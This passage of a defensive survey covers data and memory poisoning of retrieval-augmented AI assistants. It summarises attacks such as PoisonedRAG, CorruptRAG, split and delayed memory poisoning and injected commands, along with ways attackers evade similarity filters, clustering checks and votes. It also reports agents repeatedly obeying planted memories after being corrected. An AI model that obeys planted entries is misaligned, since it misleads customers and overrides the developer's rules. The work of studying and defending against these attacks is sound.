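| Comparison with trusted records | Contradictions with, say, the manual | Anything the records don't cover |
| Account limits | The account's age, its number of entries, near-duplicates | Whether the content is true, and whether one person holds several accounts |

The March ticket is hard to screen because it is true but misleading. An employee who knew the returns policy would probably flag "90 days", and so would a program that compared tickets with the manual. But the customer was telling the truth about her own return, so rejecting the ticket because it contradicts the manual would discard an accurate record of an exception. Accepting it because it is true would let a misleading entry in. Someone would have to edit the ticket to make clear that it applies only to her order, which takes more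 work than approving or rejecting it.

Human approval suits small, stable collections. Lin and colleagues describe VerificAgent, in which people audit an agent's candidate memories before the system freezes them as a set of rules. A shop could handle its manual this way, but reading every ticket with the same care might take nearly as much work as answering it.

Automatic classifiers can screen more text, but they mostly recognise how attacks are worded. *Utility Under Attack* tested a four-stage filter in a memory product made by the author's company. The filter checks an entry's format, looks for passwords and other secrets, matches known injection phrases and, for text from untrusted sources, can ask a language model to judge the entry. It caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections and flagged only 1.5% of harmless sentences that contained typical injection words, but it refused none of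 360 plainly worded false statements.

In one of them, a user asks how many playlists he has and the assistant answers 15, but the true number is 20. The exchange looks normal to anyone who doesn't know the true number, so a better classifier of the same kind would probably miss it too. The 360 false statements, three for each of 120 questions, made up about 1.2% of the store and cut the share of correct answers from 85% to 30%. The attacker in this test knew the questions and reused their wording, and a false statement ranked first in the search every time.

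Account limits restrict submissions without screening their content. A shop might hold back tickets from week-old accounts, cap the number of entries per person, or merge near-identical tickets. These limits should hinder attacks that rely on repetition, such as PoisonedRAG. They would do less against CorruptRAG, which needs only one document, or against someone who opens accounts early and waits. PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG didn't test account limits, so this is an inference from their results. Holding back tickets would also delay genuine new customers.

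A stricter rule about what an agent may save can also help. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that attacks succeeded much less often on OpenClaw, which saves less, than on Hermes. Both agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, but they differ in other ways, so the saving policy may not explain the whole gap.

Some entries become harmful only after they are stored. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 1,227 cases, also called MemPoison but separate from the attack of that name. In some cases, the attacker splits a false claim across several ordinary-looking entries, which the agent later combines. In others, an entry has no effect until a particular task comes up, such as the monthly financial report. Consistency checks at storage stopped many of the openly harmful single entries but didn't reliably stop either of these delayed kinds.

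### How many warnings are right

Even an accurate check can produce mostly false warnings if harmful entries are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 new tickets are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of harmful tickets and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. On average it catches 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 harmful tickets and flags 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200 harmless ones. The share of flags that are right is

9.5 ÷ (9.5 + 199.8) ≈ 0.045,

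or fewer than one in twenty. At five minutes per flag, an employee would spend more than 17 hours finding nine or ten harmful tickets. If the system deleted flagged tickets automatically, about 200 customers would lose a legitimate one.

Catching more of the harmful tickets would hardly change this. Even if the classifier caught all ten, fewer than 5% of its flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%.

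Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured false alarms on five long conversations that contained no attacks. A language model that read each turn before storage blocked the same three turns in each of three runs, or 9 of 2,250 turns (0.4%). At that false-alarm rate, and with 95% of attacks detected, about 19% of flagged turns would be actual attacks. Bhowmik found no detectable loss of accuracy, and the check increased the agent's token use by 1.5%.

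A second filter, which looked for eight suspicious phrases, raised no false alarms. But Bhowmik tested no attacks, and a filter that flagged nothing would get the same result. The filter in *Utility Under Attack* caught no plain false statements, so if attackers used only those, every flag would be a false alarm. This holds even though the filter refused only 109 of 124,462 genuine exchanges (0.09%), a rate that looks low enough for half its flags to be right.

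Bhowmik also had the same model judge memories at retrieval, using only a short extracted fact without the original conversation. The model withheld 2.2% of the memories it judged, and an audit found a good reason in the text for only 2 of 50 sampled decisions. The two checks used different instructions, so the missing conversation may not fully explain these results.

### Hostility that survives a summary

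Many memory systems store a summary instead of the original conversation, and an operator might check only the summary. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, found that a summary can pass that check and still make later replies more hostile. Similarly, the code stored in EHRAgent's records could still contain a user's local rule after cleaning.

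The researchers simulated discussions on a Reddit-like forum, with GPT-4o-mini playing all the participants. They told the first participant to be hostile in one version of each discussion and constructive in the other. The other participants all received the same neutral instructions. Each later participant saw a running summary of the discussion and the message it was replying to. A classifier called Detoxify scored the texts from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold for toxicity.

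Across 200 pairs of discussions, every summary passed. The average score was 0.085 for summaries of hostile discussions and 0.0007 for the others. The replies that followed averaged 0.141 after a hostile start and 0.001 after a constructive one. The researchers call this difference the sub-threshold propagation gap:

gap = average toxicity of next replies (hostile start, summary below 0.5) − the same average (constructive start) = 0.140.

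In one example, the summary left out the insults but kept the confrontation, and the next participant replied with hostility. Some of the gap may come from the earlier message that participants saw beside the summary. When they saw only the summary, the gap was 0.097, so the summary alone could account for much of the effect.

Wang and colleagues then compared ways of cleaning the text. The last column shows how much a hostile start changed the average toxicity of all later replies.

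| Cleaning step | Remaining gap | Difference in later replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.168 |
| Rewriting at the summary stage | 0.086 | 0.024 |
| Blocking at the summary stage | 0.103 | 0.041 |
| Rewriting messages before the summary | 0.0006 | 0.007 |
| Redacting messages before the summary | 0.0004 | 0.003 |

At the summary stage, rewriting worked somewhat better than blocking, but both left more than 60% of the gap. Cleaning the messages first almost eliminated the gap with either method. The researchers conclude that systems should clean text before summarising it.

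However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Cleaning a message early also cleans the copy that the next participant reads directly, while cleaning the summary appears to leave that copy untouched. Results with a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, don't clearly support the conclusion either. Its gap started at only 0.015 and fell to 0.003 when only the memory was cleaned and to 0.005 when only the messages were, a difference too small to mean much.

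The study measured tone, but summaries of support tickets might bias answers in a similar way. Suppose the system condenses a few furious complaints into "customers report serious frustration with this machine". No toxicity filter would flag this summary, but the assistant might steer buyers towards another machine that breaks just as often.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Some harmful entries will get past any check, so an operator also needs a way to find them after a wrong answer. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents RAGForensics, which takes a wrong answer that a user has reported through a feedback button and uses it, along with the question, to look for the passages responsible. This relies on someone noticing the mistake, and the June customer would have no reason to doubt the 90-day limit until the shop refused his return.

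Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, tried to find the planted answer without a complaint. Their method, TRACE, measures how strongly each token in a retrieved passage affects the model:

influence(token) = ‖∇ log Pr(y | text)‖.

Here y is a fixed opening, "Yes, the answer is:", and the gradient ∇ measures how much a slight change in the token's embedding would change the model's probability of writing that opening. TRACE takes the five most influential tokens from each passage, ignoring punctuation, common words and words from the question, and joins neighbouring ones into phrases. In the balanced setting, it keeps phrases that recur in at least four passages. It then repeats the measurement with each of these phrases in place of y, and raises an alarm if the same influential words recur in at least three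 passages.

The researchers tested TRACE on PoisonedRAG's questions, with five planted passages for each question and five passages retrieved. In the balanced setting, TRACE detected about 88% of poisoned sets and raised false alarms on about 13% of clean ones, averaged over three small models. In a more sensitive setting, it detected 95–100% of poisoned sets and was faster than the researchers' own version of RAGForensics, which detected 85–99%. In that setting, TRACE also identified the attacker's answer about 90% of the time on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO and over 70% of the time on HotpotQA, counting a single matching token as a success.

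Because attacks are rare, most alarms would be false here too. If the system retrieved poisoned passages for 10 of 10,000 questions, TRACE's balanced setting would produce about 9 correct alarms and 1,300 false ones. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend it only as a first screen.

True passages can also repeat the same answer. On 17 questions where at least three genuine passages supported the correct answer, TRACE's false-alarm rate rose to 39%. An alarm covers the whole set of retrieved passages, so someone still has to decide which are false. The method also can't be expected to catch a single planted document like the March ticket. It requires access to the model's gradients, which companies that sell a model as an online service don't usually provide.

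An operator without that access can remove a passage, ask the question again and see whether the answer changes. This test can mislead when passages work together. Gao and colleagues write Δᵢ for the change in the answer when the tester removes passage i, and Δᵢⱼ for the change when the tester removes both i and j. The interaction between the two passages is

Ωᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − Δᵢⱼ.

Suppose two tickets both give the limit as 90 days. Removing either one changes nothing, because the other remains, so a tester who removed only one passage at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Removing both corrects the answer. If a corrected answer counts as 1, Ω = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. If an attacker has instead split a claim across two entries, removing either one corrects the answer, and Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Testing every pair among ten passages takes 45 runs, so an operator would probably reserve it for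 serious complaints.

### Corrections that leave the record in place

The easiest response to finding a bad entry is to tell the assistant the right answer. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Steering*, tested whether such a correction lasts. They gave agents pairs of tools, one safe and one risky, and planted a memory with an instruction to use the risky one. The agents ran on GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

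In one test, the researchers corrected the agent in writing after it had used the wrong tool, then gave it more tasks in the same session. The unwanted behaviour returned in 100% of trials with every model. The correction left the planted memory in the store, and the agent retrieved it again for later tasks. Similarly, if an employee tells the June customer that the limit is 30 days, the next customer may still get the wrong answer.

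A separate test mixed one harmful record with 100 harmless ones. The attack still succeeded 91.7% of the time with GPT-5 mini, 94.4% with Claude and 100% with Gemini. Sunil and colleagues got the opposite result with only six genuine records, but two of those records were about the patient the attack targeted.

Summarising text before storage reduced the share of attacks that planted a record from 97–100% to 61–64%. The records that were stored still worked every time, so summarising helped only by keeping others out.

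Xu and colleagues also put the developer's rules and users' preferences in separate stores, and told the agent that the rules took priority. In one of the two software frameworks they tested, this cut the attack's success rate to 8.3% for GPT-5 mini and 2.8% for Claude, but only to 63.9% for Gemini. In the other, Gemini's rate did not change. The agents sometimes treated a strongly worded preference as a rule even when they had also been given the real rule.

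### Removing an entry and everything made from it

If the record is the cause, someone has to remove it. For the March ticket, a sound removal would take five steps:

1. Take the ticket and everything known to come from it out of search, so that nobody receives the false limit during the repair.
2. Delete the ticket and its copies.
3. Find the summaries, saved conversations and skills that the system made from it, and delete them or write them again from the remaining sources.
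4. Rebuild the index and clear saved answers, since an old embedding or cached reply can outlast the text.
5. Ask the affected questions again in new sessions and in several wordings, and compare the answers with those from before the removal.

*Always-On Agents* likewise describes a repair method in which the system first withdraws everything derived from a deleted source, then restores only what it has checked. Lowering an entry's search rank is a weaker measure that leaves some version of the entry in storage. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes this kind of forgetting from deletion.

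The third step is usually the hardest. *Always-On Agents* points out that lossy summarisation can destroy the record of which sources went into each summary. A claim in a user's profile may then stay active after the conversation it came from has been removed.

Even a complete record creates a problem if each summary draws on too much text. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) tested a cautious rule that deletes every memory whose writer had seen the deleted text, directly or through an earlier summary. Deleting a random 1% of conversation turns erased 74.8% of the derived memories. If a memory depends on f turns and the system deletes each turn with probability p, the memory survives with probability of about

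(1 − p)ᶠ.

If each turn has a 1% chance of being deleted, a memory that depends on four turns survives 96% of the time, but one that depends on 126 survives 28% of the time. The researchers reran the experiment on two conversations, having the model write memories from four turns at a time without retrieving earlier ones. The share of memories erased by deleting 1% of turns fell from 64.4% to 3.9%.

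Answer quality also fell less with the smaller windows. Lin and colleagues measured it on ten conversations, before the system rebuilt any memories. After a 1% deletion, the answer score fell from 27.8 to 13.8 out of 100 when the memories summarised whole sessions, but only from 31.8 to 30.7 with four-turn windows. A shop that expects to delete tickets would therefore do better with many small summaries than with one digest of returns questions.

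Checking that deleted facts are gone takes more than a few ordinary questions. *MemCut* (2026) tested whether such facts could still be recovered from what remained. In one test with a DeepSeek model and a memory system called MemoryBank, ordinary retrieval recovered 85% of the facts before deletion and 24% after the last stage of clean-up. A model that received the related surviving records directly still recovered 84%. A tester who relied on ordinary searches would have missed most of the recoverable facts, and a differently worded question might bring them back. These figures are for facts that a model could assemble from several entries, and other kinds of fact gave different results.

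### Going back to an earlier copy

When the trail is missing, an operator can restore a snapshot, a saved copy of the whole memory. A snapshot from February would contain neither the March ticket nor anything made from it, so nobody would have to find the derived entries one by one. But restoring it would also remove every legitimate ticket and correction added since February, and could bring back text that customers later asked the shop to delete.

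Lin and colleagues therefore require a restored memory to follow today's deletion and access rules. If t₀ is the time of the snapshot and t is the present, the condition is

L(rollback(Mₜ, t₀)) = Pₜ(L(Mₜ₀)),

where M is the memory at a given time, L is the part of it in live use, and Pₜ applies the current rules to the old copy. The shop would restore February's tickets, then repeat any deletions and permission changes made since.

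A more selective repair keeps entries that have independent support and recomputes only those that depended on the bad one. Lin and colleagues cite a study in which this improved immediate recovery and used fewer resources, though some faults came back. It also requires records of where entries came from, which restoring a full snapshot does not. Neither method recovers a refund that the shop has already paid, so the operator needs a log of which actions relied on the deleted entry.

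## Comparing retrieved passages before answering

When a ticket arrives, nobody knows which question will retrieve it or what other text will appear beside it. Once a customer asks about returns, the system has the question and the competing passages, and it can compare the passages before it answers. Some methods remove passages that look suspicious next to the others. Others get a separate answer from each passage and combine the answers. Both approaches rely on agreement between passages, but agreement can have opposite effects. A filter may treat five similar passages as signs of an attack, while a voting method counts them as five votes for the same answer.

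### Removing passages that look too similar

Passages written to push the same false answer to the same question tend to resemble each other. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) measured this on MS-MARCO, where similarity averaged 0.976 between planted passages and 0.309 between genuine ones (the maximum is 1). The paper's filter, RAGDefender, estimates how many retrieved passages are planted, then decides which to remove.

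For questions that a single passage can answer, the filter first estimates how many passages are planted. It uses embeddings to split the passages into two groups. It picks the five most distinctive words in the retrieved text and counts the passages that contain at least three of them. If more than half do, it assumes that the larger group is planted. Otherwise, it assumes that the smaller group is, and in either case it uses the size of that group as the estimate. The filter then finds the most similar pairs of passages and removes the passages that feature most strongly in those pairs, up to the estimated number.

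Suppose the retailer's search returns seven passages. Three are near-identical tickets claiming a 90-day limit, and the others are the returns page, a descaling guide, a warranty note and a ticket about a late delivery. The three tickets form one group and share the distinctive words. Three is less than half of seven, so the filter estimates that three passages are planted. The three most similar pairs of passages all come from those tickets, so the filter removes the tickets and the model reads the other four.

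When a question needs facts from several passages, the genuine passages cover different subjects, so the filter uses a different estimate. It counts the passages whose mean and median similarity to the rest are both higher than is typical for the set.

Kim and colleagues tested RAGDefender with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, two sizes of Llama 2 and two of Vicuna. On Natural Questions, with 20 planted passages and 5 genuine ones, it cut PoisonedRAG's success rate against Gemini from 89% to 2%. On MS-MARCO, attacks succeeded 7% of the time on average across the six models when there were as many planted passages as genuine ones, and 11–12% of the time when there were six times as many. In a test without an attack, accuracy fell by 2% with Gemini and did not change with the other models. The filter makes no extra calls to a language model and took about 0.8 seconds per run on an ordinary processor.

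An attacker who knows about the filter can make the planted passages less alike. When Kim and colleagues tried this on MS-MARCO, the attack succeeded 15% of the time with the filter and 97% without it. Attacks that reworded the passages in other ways succeeded 8–13% of the time. The filter did much worse in BlendedRAG, a system that combines several kinds of search, where attacks still succeeded 62% of the time on average. Its results were also inconsistent when the system retrieved more than ten passages.

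The filter looks for groups of similar passages, and a single planted document does not form one. In one test with one such document, on HotpotQA with the smaller Vicuna model, the attack succeeded 20% of the time. That attack was designed to use several documents, and the researchers did not test CorruptRAG, which needs only one.

A more serious problem is that honest passages can also be alike. On Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, each question came with one passage that contained the answer and others that were only loosely related, so the honest passages had little to agree on. Suppose that nine honest passages give the 30-day limit in similar words and one planted ticket says 90. Because more than half of the passages would share the distinctive words, the filter would treat the larger group as planted, remove the nine honest passages and keep the false one. The small loss of accuracy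 on clean questions is therefore weak evidence of how the filter would perform on a store that repeats its facts.

### Keeping the majority

Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, assume that most retrieved passages are genuine. Their system retrieves 50 passages, of which at most five are planted in the main tests, and can apply three checks:

- The cluster check computes new embeddings with a different network from the one used for search. It sorts the passages into three clusters and keeps the largest.
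- The opening check removes a passage if its first 20 tokens nearly repeat the question.
- The memory check has a language model answer the question without any passages. The model then removes passages that clearly contradict its answer, unless they contain evidence of a legitimate update. If it is unsure, it keeps the passage.

With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the cluster and opening checks together cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 67% to 3% on Natural Questions, from 87% to 14% on HotpotQA and from 64% to 4% on MS-MARCO. They added about 12 milliseconds per question. Under attack, the defended system answered 74%, 58% and 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 76%, 74% and 82% for an undefended system not under attack. These figures don't measure how much the filter reduces accuracy when the store is clean.

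The opening check provided most of the protection, reducing the success rate on Natural Questions to 4% on its own. It works because the black-box version of PoisonedRAG starts each poisoned passage with the question. When Bin Munir and colleagues paraphrased that opening, the attack succeeded 32% of the time with both checks, not far below the 45% without any defence. Adding the memory check lowered the success rate to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but added 16–19 seconds per question.

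The cluster check needs a long list of passages. When the system retrieved only five, attacks succeeded 85–93% of the time. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute this to unreliable clustering, but it may also be because five planted passages can fill the whole list. An operator has to choose the number of passages and the filter together, because RAGDefender becomes less reliable above ten passages and TRIS needs at least ten.

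The memory check helps only if the model already knows something about the answer. In a test on ten questions about events after the model's training, the check removed nothing, true or false. It would probably do the same for questions about a shop's returns policy. The exception for updates may be another weakness, because CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG both present the false answer as a recent correction. Bin Munir and colleagues did not test either attack.

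### Answering from each passage separately

When a model reads all the passages together, one of them can discredit the rest, which is how CorruptRAG works. Xiang, Wu and colleagues prevented this with RobustRAG, which normally gives the model each passage in a separate call (*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, 2024). Korn's debate system also separates the passages, but a false passage can still influence the other answers through the debate's arguments.

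RobustRAG can combine the separate answers by keyword:

1. The model answers the question from each passage alone, or writes "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help.
2. Ordinary software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts each keyword once per answer.
3. It keeps the keywords whose count reaches min(0.2n, 3), where n is the number of passages that produced an answer. With ten answers, a keyword must appear in at least two.
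4. The model writes the final answer from the surviving keywords, without seeing the passages again.

Counting keywords lets the system match "30 days" with "You have 30 days to return it". A ticket that repeats "90 days" a hundred times adds only one to that phrase's count.

Another version combines the answers while the model is writing. For each new token, the model calculates probabilities from each passage separately. The software then adds up each token's probabilities across the passages and picks the token with the highest total. One passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. For longer texts, if the leading token isn't far enough ahead, the system uses the token the model would have written without any passages.

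Xiang and colleagues tested both versions on web pages from Google Search, with one planted passage among ten. With Llama 2 7B, injected commands succeeded on 93–97% of short-answer questions without the defence and 5–12% with it. For false passages, the success rate fell from 38–76% to 3–11%. Accuracy without an attack hardly changed, going from 61% to 61–64% on one question set and from 57% to 53–56% on the other. The loss was sometimes larger for short biographies, where the average score fell from 71.8 to between 62.2 and 70.6 out of 100.

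With Mistral 7B, RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as the ordinary system. It makes ten separate calls, but each reads only one passage, which limits the extra computation.

### How many planted passages a vote can withstand

For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG simply takes a majority vote, and Xiang and colleagues can prove that the result will hold under certain conditions. Suppose the search returns ten passages about the returns limit. Seven support the correct answer of 30 days, two support 14 days and one supports neither. The worst an attacker can do is replace supporters of the correct answer with passages that support the runner-up. Replacing two leaves

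7 − 2 = 5 votes against 2 + 2 = 4,

so the correct answer still wins. Replacing three leaves

7 − 3 = 4 votes against 2 + 3 = 5,

and the wrong answer wins. In general, if s passages support the winner, r support the runner-up and the attacker replaces c, the answer is safe when

s − c > r + c, or c < (s − r) ÷ 2.

Here (7 − 2) ÷ 2 = 2.5, so the vote can withstand two planted passages but not three. An attacker who can only add passages may do less damage, because the new passages displace the lowest-ranked ones, which may not support the correct answer.

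The keyword and token versions have similar but more complicated guarantees. With one planted passage among ten, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer for 69–71% of multiple-choice questions and 26–38% of short-answer questions. The guarantee holds whatever the planted passage contains, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works. The system may still answer the other questions correctly, but this isn't guaranteed. The calculation requires clean passages and the correct answer, so developers can use it to rate a system during testing but not to tell customers which live answers are safe.

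The guarantee also requires a limit on the number of passages the attacker controls, because an attacker who controls all ten wins any vote. Xiang and colleagues could guarantee nothing when half the passages were planted. They consider a low limit reasonable for web search, since an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top websites.

But one person can write several passages, and each passage gets a vote. A customer who files tickets from three accounts gets three votes, enough to overturn the answer in the example. Someone could also use several accounts to comment on three threads in one subreddit, and each thread would count as a separate passage. In the WARP experiments, about two in ten of the addresses the agents retrieved led to pages that the public can write on. That would be just within the example's limit, but the share could be much higher for questions that people mostly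 discuss on forums.

An operator could allow only one vote per website or verified customer. RobustRAG can already group passages that are next to each other in the search results and produce one answer per group. An operator could group them by source instead, so that a subreddit would have one vote however many threads someone edited. But the honest opinions of many independent members would also count only once, and a person with several verified accounts would still have several votes.

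### Comparing defences under one protocol

These studies used different attacks, models and numbers of planted passages. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 attacks and 7 defences under the same conditions, with GPT-4o-mini reading five passages per question. The table shows results for three of the attacks on Natural Questions. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the share of correct answers. Without an attack or a defence, the system answered 82% of these questions correctly.

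| Defence | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG (fluent version) | Injected command |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% / 27% | 88% / 4% | 94% / 2% |
| Rephrasing the question | 62% / 25% | 83% / 4% | 93% / 1% |
| Filter for unpredictable text | 60% / 27% | 89% / 4% | 94% / 3% |
| Filter for unusually large embeddings | 61% / 27% | 89% / 4% | 94% / 3% |
| InstructRAG (model explains its use of the passages) | 57% / 39% | 62% / 37% | 41% / 54% |
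| AstuteRAG (model adds what it remembers) | 58% / 39% | 69% / 23% | 42% / 42% |
| RobustRAG | 31% / 43% | 26% / 46% | 28% / 39% |
| TrustRAG | 5% / 68% | 4% / 70% | 3% / 72% |

TrustRAG clearly has the best results in this table. It clusters the passages, removes suspicious ones, and has the model answer from the remaining passages and its own knowledge. But Zhang and colleagues found in its logs that it often removed all five passages, even when all of them were genuine.

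Their other results suggest that TrustRAG mostly relied on the model's memory. They made two larger versions of each store by adding 5 or 30 correct passages per question. Across the attacks that aimed for a specific wrong answer, the extra passages barely changed TrustRAG's accuracy on Natural Questions, which was 68–72% with the original store, 67–73% with 5 extra passages and 70–73% with 30. With 30 extra passages, an undefended system under the PoisonedRAG attack was correct 89% of the time, and TrustRAG lowered this to 73% without reducing the attack's 3% success rate. The model's memory would not help if a filter removed the shop's returns page.

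Adding true passages was an effective defence even without any other protection. PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% with 5 extra passages and 3% with 30. The success rate of the fluent version of CorruptRAG fell from 88% to 50% with 5 and 20% with 30. Zhang and colleagues started each extra passage with the question, as PoisonedRAG does, so these passages were unusually easy to retrieve. A shop could try the same by putting customers' common questions at the top of the relevant manual pages.

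RobustRAG's results depend heavily on the test. These are PoisonedRAG's success rates on Natural Questions in four studies:

| Study | Model | Retrieved passages | No defence | RobustRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B | 1 planted, 9 genuine | 37–38% | 5–12% |
| Bin Munir and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5 planted, 45 genuine | 67% | 2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Almost all 5 planted | 62% | 31% |
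| Kim and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20 planted, 5 genuine | 89% | 69% |

RobustRAG did well when genuine passages were in the majority and badly when they weren't, which is consistent with its stated limits. The comparison that favours RAGDefender therefore tests RobustRAG outside those limits, but it is still a useful warning for operators who can't keep planted passages in the minority.

The benchmark does not include RAGDefender or TRIS. Bin Munir and colleagues more recently compared their own system, TRIS, with TrustRAG and a simplified copy of RobustRAG. In the main test on HotpotQA, RobustRAG answered only 5% of questions correctly. When they repeated the test on 30 questions with the same setting, it answered 53% correctly, and they could not explain the difference. With a better setting, RobustRAG reached 67% accuracy and an attack success rate of 3%, both better than TRIS's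 results in its larger test. The researchers therefore don't claim that TRIS stops more attacks than a well-tuned rival. Its clearest advantage is that its two fast checks need only one call to the language model per question, while RobustRAG needed 31–36.

### Where agreement misleads

Many facts have only one source. Even on Natural Questions, Zhang and colleagues found that most searches returned only one passage with the correct answer. If the manual's returns page is the only passage that answers a customer's question, a single planted ticket with a different answer ties the vote. RobustRAG's keyword version would do no better, because with two answers its threshold is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and both "30 days" and "90 days" pass. The model then has to choose between them without knowing which came from the manual.

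A correct report can also be in the minority. Suppose a customer asks whether a coffee machine is safe to use. Eight older passages say it is, and a new recall notice says it isn't. The notice would lose a majority vote. RobustRAG would drop the warning before the model wrote its final answer, because a keyword would need to appear in two of the nine answers. TRIS might remove the notice because it is outside the largest cluster. RAGDefender might keep the notice and discard the other eight passages, but it would do the same if the notice were false.

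Knowing each passage's date and issuer would help here, since a manufacturer's recall notice should override older tickets. Xiang and colleagues don't use timestamps because attackers can manipulate them. That is sensible for the open web, but a shop can trust the dates and authors it records for its own manual.

Some questions need facts from several passages. To tell a customer whether he can still return a machine, the assistant needs his purchase date from the order record and the time limit from the manual. A model that reads only one of these should reply "I don't know", so there would be no answers to vote on. Xiang and colleagues tested only questions that one passage could answer, and suggest splitting harder questions into parts. Each part would then need its own vote, and an attacker would have to win only one of those votes to corrupt the final answer.

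Filters have trouble with these questions too. Adding the memory check to TRIS's other two checks raised the attack success rate on HotpotQA from 12% to 31%, because the memory check also removed genuine evidence. Bin Munir and colleagues describe a false passage that passed all three checks. It copied the style of the genuine Wikipedia text and changed only the answer. RAGDefender has a separate rule for questions that need several passages, but an operator would have to know which kind of question a customer was asking to choose the right rule.

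A vote can also reinforce a slant that most contributors share. Suppose nine passages each have a 60% chance of favouring the correct answer. A majority vote then gets it right 73% of the time. If a common bias lowers each passage's chance to 40%, the vote is right only 27% of the time, which is worse than relying on one passage. Both figures assume that contributors judge independently. If all nine copied the same review, the vote would be no more reliable than that review.

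Complaints about the retailer's more popular coffee machine would win such a vote because there are more of them, and there would be no reason to filter out honest tickets. These four studies can't show how often this happens, since they score questions by whether the system gave a particular correct or false answer. Sales figures would correct the error by converting complaint counts into failure rates, but a search for passages similar to "Which machine is more reliable?" is unlikely to return a sales table.
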